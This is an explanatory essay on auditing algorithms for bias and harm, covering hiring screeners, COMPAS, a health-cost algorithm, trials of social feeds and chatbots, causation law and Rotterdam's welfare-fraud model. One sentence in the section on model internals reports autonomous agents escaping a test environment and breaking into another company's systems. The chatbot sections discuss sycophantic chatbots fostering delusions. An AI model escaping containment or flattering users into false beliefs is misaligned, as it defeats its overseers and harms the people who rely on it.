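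Several federal agencies that dropped disparate impact from their rules for federally funded programmes stated that statistics on group outcomes can still help prove intentional discrimination. The National Law Review warns employers that an unfavourable analysis could be used as evidence against them, and advises them to have lawyers direct the work so that legal privilege protects it. If employers follow this advice, more of the best audits will be unavailable to outsiders.

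Federal investigators will also have less to start from. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end a rule dating from 1966, under which large companies had to submit yearly figures on their workers' sex, race and ethnicity. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), investigators often looked at these reports first when opening an inquiry, although the figures were usually not enough to prove discrimination. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies misused the data to favour some groups, and that the agency can still subpoena what it needs. Because the reports covered existing workers and not applicants, investigators could not use them to determine what a screener did, but could use them to help choose which employer's screener to examine. The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines. The National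 Law Review reported that the agency had projected final action for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. If the EEOC does rescind its part, courts, states and auditors can still use the four-fifths ratio, which is simple arithmetic. New York City's mandatory bias audits already report a ratio of this kind.

### An age limit at iTutorGroup

Proof of intent makes the three steps unnecessary. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors to teach English online to students in China. According to the complaint, the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and in 2020 the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States for this reason. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay the rejected applicants a total of $365,000.

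Stewart attributes the EEOC's success to patterns across many applicants' results. According to the complaint, the case began with one applicant, who gave her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. The next day she sent the same application with a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. This paired test showed that her real date of birth had kept her from getting an interview. She could not tell from it how many others the company had rejected or who they were, so the company's records were needed.

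People often describe the case as the EEOC's first settlement over AI, though the software seems to have applied a fixed age limit, which doesn't require machine learning. Such a rule is easy to identify in the records because the selection rate drops to zero at the age limit. If a trained model scores recent graduates higher, the selection rate declines gradually with age, and an employer can more easily explain that pattern as a preference for current skills.

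### Two ways of being right about COMPAS

Selection rates do not reflect what people later did. Auditors who have records of those outcomes can also compare a system's errors, but they can count those errors in more than one way. COMPAS, a program Northpointe sold to US courts, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider such scores, though the defendant could not examine how the program calculated his score.

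In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They matched the scores by name and date of birth to court records, and looked for new charges over the next two years. They treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk". Their published counts were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
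|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent of white defendants (349 of 1,488) had received a higher-risk score, which is a false positive. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had received a lower-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants.

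Northpointe's researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, replied that ProPublica had divided by the wrong totals, because a judge knows who has a high score but not who will reoffend. Of the Black defendants with higher-risk scores, 63 percent reoffended, compared with 59 percent of the white ones. A high score therefore meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, a property called predictive parity.

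Both calculations are correct and come from the same table. They conflict because the groups had different base rates: 51 percent of the Black defendants in the table reoffended, and 39 percent of the white ones. Suppose a program is equally good for two groups of 1,000 people, in the sense that it flags 70 percent of the reoffenders in each group and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The program correctly flags 350 of them, so it must flag about 583 people in total, including about 233 of the 500 non-reoffenders, or 47 percent. In the second group, 400 people reoffend, and by the same calculation the program wrongly flags about 187 of the 600 non-reoffenders, or 31 percent.

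Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If p is the base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and TPR the share of reoffenders whom the program flags, then:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

When the base rate p differs between two groups, better engineering cannot make PPV and both error rates equal across them unless the program makes no false accusations. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a given score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in every group, the average scores of reoffenders and of non-reoffenders cannot both be equal across groups unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

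Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters. A Black defendant who would not have reoffended can reasonably complain that people like him face twice the risk of a wrong label because of their race. A judge can reply that two people with the same score should get the same treatment. One way to equalise the false positive rates is to require a higher score before detaining Black defendants, but this treats people differently by race, which the Constitution allows the state to do only in very narrow circumstances. In employment, Title VII expressly forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that equalising the rates in Broward County would result in about 7 percent more violent crime by released defendants than using a single threshold that detained the same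 number of people.

The data don't determine which of these measures to use. A statute may settle the choice for a particular decision, as in disparate impact cases, where the first step is to compare selection rates. Where no statute does, the choice is a moral one about who should bear the errors. An auditor who reports only one measure has already made that choice, so she should report the full table and say which rule she is applying.

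The base rates are also open to dispute. ProPublica counted new charges rather than new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and Northpointe's predictive parity may hold for arrests but not for crimes. Matias Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that ProPublica had also mistakenly kept some reoffenders whom its own two-year cutoff should have excluded, which inflated the overall reoffending rate by about a quarter. This hardly affected the error rates that ProPublica emphasised, because they are calculated separately among reoffenders and non-reoffenders. But it made the reoffending rates within each risk category, which Northpointe relied on, too high for both Black and white defendants.

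### Health costs as a measure of need

A recorded outcome can also be the wrong one to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for a programme with additional nurses and appointments. The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with their diagnoses, test results and costs.

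At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they had 26 percent more chronic illnesses. The program predicted patients' costs, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked it only against cost, the outcome the developer had chosen, would have found nothing wrong.

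The researchers estimated the effect in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent when the model predicted costs, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The second difference is smaller but is a better guide to what a hospital could have achieved, because a hospital would have had to select patients using a model, without hindsight.

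This is close to the evidence a claimant needs at the third step of a disparate impact case, which is evidence of a working alternative with less disparate impact. Whether the alternative is "equally effective" depends on the purpose. It is better at finding sick patients, but a hospital that really aimed to reduce spending could argue that cost was the right target.

The developer, which press reports identified as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, the company tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, asking it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.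 Optum answered that the cost score was only one of several things doctors were supposed to consider. The letter does not seem to have led to a fine. The study measured who qualified for the care program, not how much the program would have helped them, so it did not establish that any particular patient's health suffered.

### Defects in the records

Organisations usually see outcomes only for the people they select. An employer knows how its new staff perform but not how rejected applicants would have performed. A screener that wrongly rejects capable women can therefore look accurate for years, because the employer never sees those women's work. An employer can detect such mistakes by advancing a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject and following their progress. Where it has not done so, the auditor can look for decision-makers who differ in strictness but receive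 similar cases. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) did this for bail, using the defendants whom lenient New York judges released to estimate what would have happened if similar defendants jailed by stricter judges had been released.

Decision records often don't list people's demographic group either. US lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so analysts infer it from surnames and neighbourhoods. Random errors make a disparity look smaller. If two groups are equally large, the true gap is 10 points and the method misclassifies 15 percent of each group, the measured gap is only 7 points. But the errors may not be random. A Black applicant who lives in a mostly white and prosperous area is more likely to be classified as white, and may also be more likely to get the loan. Counting successful Black applicants as white makes the gap look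 larger than it is, as Jiahao Chen and colleagues showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019). Inferred race may be good enough to estimate a disparity if the auditor tests the method on people whose race is known, but it is a poor basis for deciding which individuals should receive compensation.

A vendor's records are also harder to interpret because they combine many employers. The 400 men and 270 women who advanced in the earlier example could have come from two employers that each selected men and women at the same rate. Suppose the first employer advances 60 percent of its applicants and the second 20 percent. If 500 men apply to each, 300 advance at the first and 100 at the second. If 225 women apply to the first and 675 to the second, 135 advance at each. The combined rates are 40 percent for men and 30 percent for women, although neither employer's rates differ by sex. Pooling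 can also hide a real disparity, when one employer's preference for men offsets another's for women. An auditor should compare men and women within each employer, and preferably within each vacancy, before combining the results.

*Mobley v. Workday* is a lawsuit over hiring software that many employers use. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join. She reasoned that the same evidence could show whether Workday's system disadvantaged older people, however much weight individual employers gave its recommendations. The ruling was preliminary, and Workday can argue later that the applicants' situations differ too much for a collective case. Whether anyone can compare the outcomes of older and younger applicants at each employer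 will depend largely on which applicant data the plaintiffs can obtain.

A disparity may also predate the system. Suppose that before the employer bought its screener, recruiters advanced 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, as the program does now. The employer will argue that the program has not made matters worse. That is not a complete defence under Title VII, because a worker has to show that the current practice causes a disparity, not that the disparity has grown. But the employer has a stronger argument if the screener only reflects a difference in qualifications that arose at school or in previous jobs, since the Supreme Court has said that defendants should not be held liable for racial disparities they did not create. Comparing the years before and after the purchase will not show whether the program affected the disparity if the employer changed its advertisements or the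 job market shifted in the same month.

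## Experiments and population studies of whether a system caused harm

To find out whether its screener caused a disparity, an employer needs to know what would have happened to the same applicants, in the same month, if recruiters had read their applications without the screener. Statisticians call this the counterfactual. A system caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. Researchers therefore assign people at random to a group with the system or a group without it, as testers randomly assign names to résumés. Apart from chance, the difference in outcomes between the two groups is then the system's average effect.

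When a product may have injured many people, US courts consider two questions about causation. General causation is whether the product can cause this type of harm, meaning that at least some people would have avoided the harm without the product. Specific causation is whether a particular claimant would have avoided it. A randomised trial can establish general causation, but it does not show which of the people exposed to the product were injured by it.

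Researchers also have to choose what "without the system" means. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, texting a companion daily relieved loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The companion therefore looks beneficial if it replaces watching videos but harmful if it replaces texting a person. For a system that advises or replaces human decision-makers, the natural comparison is with the decisions those people make on their own, including their mistakes.

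### Judges with and without a risk score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compared a judge's decisions with and without a risk-scoring tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decides whether an arrested person can go home on a signed promise to return to court or must deposit cash bail. The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only when the case number was even. A clerk numbered the cases in sequence and prosecutors could not influence the numbers, so whether the judge saw the scores was effectively random.

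In the 1,891 cases from the first year, the judge accepted a signature 705 times with the scores and 705 times without them. The two groups were almost equal in size, so on average the tool made little difference to how often the judge accepted a signature.

The tool did affect individual defendants, however. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found in slightly updated data that the judge agreed with the tool's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. The effects cancelled out because the tool seems to have led to cash bail for some defendants and spared others from it. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52 percent after seeing it. When the tool recommended a signature, the judge imposed cash bail in 15 percent of cases without seeing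 the recommendation and 11 percent after seeing it.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody learns how a defendant who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature alone. Random assignment solves part of this problem. The share of defendants the judge needlessly asked for cash equals the share who would have behaved well on a signature, minus the share who were released on a signature and behaved well. The share who would have behaved well is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. They found no significant difference. Following the tool in every case would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring cash from people who would have behaved well without it.

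This is one county, but Dyevre (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Man and machine* and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An auditor who shows that a risk score is unfair, as ProPublica tried to do with COMPAS, still has to show that judges acted on it.

### Switching a feed on and off

During the 2020 US election, Meta let a team of academics experiment on its platforms. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that moved randomly chosen volunteers from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The samples included more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People given the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no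 effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Meta cited the project as evidence that its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

There are two reasons to doubt that interpretation. First, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the people who kept the ranked feed were using a version with more safeguards than usual. Second, the experiment only removed ranking for people who had already used ranked feeds for years.

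Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of both switching the ranked feed on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed. Among these users, switching to the ranked feed moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary). For instance, 25.2 percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed. Switching to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on these views among users who started on the ranked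 feed.

The likely explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and users who turn ranking off still follow the same accounts. If so, an experiment that removes a system can find no effect even though the system changed people when they first used it. I find this convincing as a warning about the Meta study but less so as a finding about X, because only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may react differently from everyone else. Switching the ranked feed on or off did not affect party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

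Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found that changing the content of people's feeds affected their hostility toward the opposing party. For 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed or inserted more of them. After a week, people who had seen fewer such posts rated the opposing party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years' growth in American partisan animosity, which makes a small effect sound large. They took the final measurement the day after the experiment, so the study does not show whether the effect lasted. The result supports general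 causation, meaning that this type of post can increase hostility. It does not show that X's own ranking does so, because the researchers, not X, decided which posts to move.

### Trials of chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known chatbot trial, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot that communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice. They were also assigned to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Both assignments were random, and none of the conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising or emotional dependence. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their condition.

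The link between heavy use and loneliness does not show that heavy use makes people lonely, because nobody assigned the amount of use. A person having a bad month may both talk to a chatbot more and feel lonelier. OpenAI calls the link a correlation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of using one compared with not using one.

Surveys have the same weakness. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites research linking intensive use of companion chatbots to lower well-being, particularly among people with little support offline, but people with little support also have the most reason to seek out a companion. Researchers can adjust for how lonely someone was at the start, but not for a bereavement or break-up they didn't ask about.

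In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included a comparison group that did not use a chatbot. They asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games, and found no overall effect on social health. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would probably miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and most effects in this field are smaller than that.

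*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had altered the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and each person talked to one version. The relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a large average effect over a month is very unlikely.

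The result here also depended on the choice of baseline. Participants who discussed personal problems ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than a separate group who had used the chatbot only once. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the difference reflects a missed benefit more than harm.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot can support a claim that the company should have designed it differently. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with one that stayed neutral, in a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Users of the affirming version were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The satisfaction measure was exploratory,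 so the result needs to be replicated.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent trial, in which 625 regular ChatGPT users were paid to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, whose members also met more people in person. Some of them described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Mood and general well-being did not change detectably. In the fourteen-day group, 14 percent dropped out, compared with 26 percent of the one-day group. Correcting for this difference gave similar estimates, but participants knew what they had given up, which may have influenced their answers.

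### What a null result leaves open

These trials are too small to detect rare, severe harm. Suppose a chatbot triggers a psychotic episode in one of every 100,000 users each month. A four-week trial with 2,000 people has about a 2 percent chance of including even one case, but the same rate among 100 million users would produce 1,000 cases a month. If none of the n people in a trial is harmed, the true rate is unlikely to exceed 3/n. For 2,000 people that upper limit is about one in 670, which is too high to be reassuring about psychotic episodes.

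Evidence about rare harm therefore comes mostly from case reports. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases that the Human Line Project has documented, in which long chatbot conversations left people convinced of outlandish beliefs. The paper also models how a chatbot that keeps agreeing could mislead even a perfectly rational user, which makes the mechanism plausible. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports.

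The case reports lack a comparison group. Roughly 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, so about 25,000 of 100 million chatbot users would do so even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would have talked to a chatbot about their delusions. To tell these cases from the ones a chatbot caused, investigators have to examine each person's history and conversations, as they do after a death.

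Short trials can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, although daily time spent using it made no difference. This may reflect a cumulative effect, but long-standing users may also differ from recent ones in other ways.

Experiments on scattered individuals miss effects that pass through other people. If a ranked feed rewards angry posts, politicians may write angrier ones, and users on the chronological feed will read them too. Both groups are worse off, so the difference between them may be close to zero. A teenager who leaves a platform alone may become lonelier because her classmates are still on it, even if all of them would be happier without it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a simulation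 to move a whole network to a chronological feed at once. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user but rose in about a third of the simulated runs. The accuracy of any such estimate depends on how accurately the simulation models users' influence on each other.

A staggered launch provides evidence of a system's effects on communities. Facebook opened to different US colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges that were still waiting. Poor mental health increased by about 0.085 standard deviations more at the colleges with access. Facebook had no ranked feed for most of that time, so the study is not evidence about AI, but the method would suit a chatbot that reached schools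 or regions on different dates. The comparison would fail if schools where students' mental health was already worsening adopted the chatbot first.

When a company changes a system for everyone on the same day, researchers have no unaffected community for comparison. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) instead uses earlier data to predict what people's feeds would have contained if Facebook had not changed its ranking. With this method, researchers can mistake the effects of an election or a pandemic in the same months for effects of the change.

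### From a relative risk to one person's case

Suppose a sound population study finds 150 cases of depression a year among every 10,000 heavy users of an app and 100 among every 10,000 people who are otherwise similar. The relative risk, RR, is 150/100, or 1.5. If 100 of the 150 cases would have occurred anyway, the app accounts for the other 50, and the probability that it caused any given case is:

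(RR − 1) / RR = 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 33%

A relative risk of 2 gives a 50 percent probability of causation. A civil claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not, so the formula implies that the relative risk must exceed 2.

Most effects in the trials are well below that. Kirk and colleagues counted participants who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. Emotional conversations with relationship-seeking AI produced one additional case for every 11 people, with an odds ratio of 1.70. These figures imply that about 27 percent of such users showed the pattern, compared with 18 percent otherwise, a relative risk of about 1.5. For a Dane County defendant who had to post cash after the judge saw a recommendation for it, the relative risk is 52/43, or about 1.2, so the formula gives only a 16 percent chance that the judge required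 cash because of the recommendation.

Sander Greenland and James Robins argued in *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000) that the formula measures the wrong quantity. It counts excess cases, but a product can cause a case without adding to the total. Suppose the app also protects 60 of the 100 people who would have become depressed without it, for example by putting isolated users in touch with friends. Then only 40 of the 150 cases would have occurred anyway, and the app caused the other 110, or 73 percent, although the relative risk is still 1.5. The study cannot distinguish this situation from the one in which the app caused 50 cases. Timing creates a similar problem. If an app brings on depression at 15 in someone who would otherwise have developed it at 17, a study that counts cases up to age 18 shows no excess, even though the app made her ill two years earlier.

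So even with a perfect study, the data are compatible with any figure from 33 to 100 percent. A relative risk below 2 therefore doesn't prove that causation is unlikely. This reasoning holds only if the study is sound. If the heavy users were already more depressed, the app may have caused none of the cases. The figure is also an average over everyone in the study, so it may be far off for a claimant with a family history of depression, or for one with none.

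Courts have not settled on one approach. When *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about a morning sickness drug, returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. It conceded that some people whom a drug had injured would lose under this rule. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), and also required claimants to resemble the people in the studies and to rule out other plausible causes.

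New Jersey's Supreme Court was more flexible in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), about an asbestos worker who died of colon cancer. It treated a relative risk of 2 as one piece of evidence among others, so an expert could combine a lower relative risk with facts about the worker, such as the absence of other risk factors. This approach seems better because it lets the court use what it knows about the person.

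A court can also change what the claimant has to prove. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a factory had added about 18 percent to a woman's background exposure to asbestos, which is a 15 percent chance of causation under the formula. The UK Supreme Court still held the company liable. It applied a special rule that requires proof only of a material increase in risk, which English law has for mesothelioma but not for depression or loneliness.

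### Who can run these experiments

It would be unethical for researchers to run a trial that they expected to cause psychosis, so they are least able to test the most serious harms. Milder experiments can also draw objections. In 2012 Facebook altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' feeds for a week without asking them, which caused an outcry when the results were published two years later. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent and monitored participants throughout, which protects people but also makes a trial safer than ordinary use. Taking a product away, as Zhao and colleagues did, raises fewer objections. But these trials recruited adults, while much of the litigation, including New Mexico's case against Meta, concerns children and teenagers.

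Researchers also depend on companies. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of Meta's 2020 project, judged the research trustworthy but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" because Meta's employees controlled the data and much of the work. Piccardi and colleagues avoided asking X for permission by using a browser extension, but the extension only worked on computers and could only insert posts that had already appeared in another participant's feed. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used.

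A company has none of these difficulties. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) relies on an experiment in which Twitter kept nearly 2 million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. If a company tested a chatbot on that many people, a harm that affected one user in 100,000 each month would appear about 20 times in the first month. The company could compare that number with the number of cases in an equally large group of non-users. It would then decide whether to share the result with anyone else.

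## Model internals, source code, logs and company documents

Besides the results of its own experiments, a company has the model, its training data, records of individual decisions and staff messages. Cen and Alur see great promise in testing from outside, but they accept that such tests cannot show whether a developer followed good practice and may not supply what a person needs to seek a legal remedy.

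Auditors can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as the raw score behind a yes-or-no decision or the probability a language model assigned to each word. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect the code, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the values the model calculates between input and output). Even a company that grants white-box access can withhold its training data, logs and internal documents.

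An auditor on the company's premises may also see very little. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives the example of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

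### What each source can prove

The paired test of the invented résumé screener showed that an earlier graduation date lowered candidates' scores by about six points, but not why. The code might contain a rule that deducts points, much as iTutorGroup's software apparently contained an age limit. Or the program might have learned the penalty from past hiring decisions, in which case the penalty would not be written anywhere in the code. A rule that someone wrote is much better evidence of intent than a learned penalty. A list of a model's inputs can settle a simpler question, such as whether Meta's algorithms used race and sex.

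Some courts have ordered the makers of DNA-analysis software to let defence experts examine the code. Reading a trained model is rarely enough, because its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of weights that mean little to a human reader. An auditor with full access therefore still learns most by experimenting. Full access lets her run as many experiments as she likes, on real people's records, without the company knowing what she is testing.

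Training data can show where a disparity entered. Suppose the screener was trained on recruiters' past decisions. If the recruiters favoured younger candidates about as much as the screener does, the disparity probably came from their decisions. If they advanced both groups equally often, the gap must have another source. The data may have included too few older candidates, or the developer may have chosen the wrong thing to predict, as with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs. An auditor who also has the training code can correct the suspected fault, retrain the model and see whether the gap disappears.

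Auditors can use logs to trace how a system treated a particular person. For the 58-year-old applicant who scored 57 where the employer required 60, a useful log would contain her résumé as the program received it, the version that scored it, the score, the cutoff and what the recruiter did next. With a copy of that version, an auditor could rescore the résumé with a later graduation date. If it then scored 62, the original date had kept her below the cutoff. The auditor could also use the log to rebut the defence that a person made the decision, for example if it showed that nobody opened her application.

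Internal tests and messages can prove what a company knew, and when. If the vendor sold the program in June, a staff report of the age penalty from March proves that it knew about the penalty at the time of sale, but a report from September does not. New Mexico used documents of this kind in its case against Meta. But an engineer's worried message is evidence of what one employee believed, and the engineer may have been wrong about the product.

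### The Rotterdam welfare-fraud model

Few outsiders have come as close to complete access as the journalists who examined Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model. From 2017 to 2021, the city used machine learning to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which gave each person a risk score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. During some home visits, officials reportedly counted toothbrushes, and small errors could cost people their benefits.

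The newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes what they received from Rotterdam, the only city to grant this level of access. The city provided the code that trained its model, the list of the model's 315 input variables, performance evaluations, a handbook for the city's data scientists and eventually the model itself. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. But the code of the web page that displayed the charts contained the real records, without names, of about 12,700 people. The city later confirmed that it had disclosed them by mistake. Feathers (2023) discusses the case in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*.

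The journalists made two comparisons for each variable. For gender, for example, they first compared the scores of the real men and women in the data. They then made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. This second comparison is a paired test on thousands of real records that isolates the effect of the variable. They counted a score as high risk if it would have fallen in the top tenth of scores in the original data.

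Using both comparisons, the journalists could separate the effect of a characteristic from the effect of others associated with it. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. When the journalists changed only parenthood, giving everyone one child, the ratio was 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics that parents tend to have, such as a past relationship. For gender, other characteristics partly offset the penalty for being a woman. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real data, but nearly 0.02 higher when only gender changed.

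Language had a larger effect, with the model flagging about 2.2 times as many people when the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor as when they set it to good. About 20 of the variables concerned language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high risk based on language. When the journalists combined several traits, the model flagged a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

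The training data may also explain why the model was unreliable for young people. Age was the model's most important variable, and younger people got higher scores. But only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Many cases had come from anonymous tips or from campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the data had a record of some violation, compared with 21 percent of the people the city investigated at random.

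Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 percent better at finding fraud than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that found a violation, the model would have led to about 32 violations per 100 investigations, compared with 21 for random selection. One expert reviewer called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh given the city's figure, but most of the people the model selected would still have done nothing wrong.

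The city's code included a script to check whether the model flagged people disproportionately by gender, age, district or relationship status. The handbook did not mention the script, and Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used it. Lighthouse Reports says in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that the city had never run it. The script is good evidence that someone foresaw the risk of bias, but not that anyone knew whether the model was biased. Rotterdam said that similar internal assessments had found bias it could not eliminate, and that it changed the variables four times before it withdrew the model in 2021. A claimant would want the dates of those assessments, because they could prove that the city went on using a model it knew to be biased. Government-backed auditors had also criticised the system and found that residents could not tell whether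 the algorithm had flagged them, according to the WIRED and Lighthouse story published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

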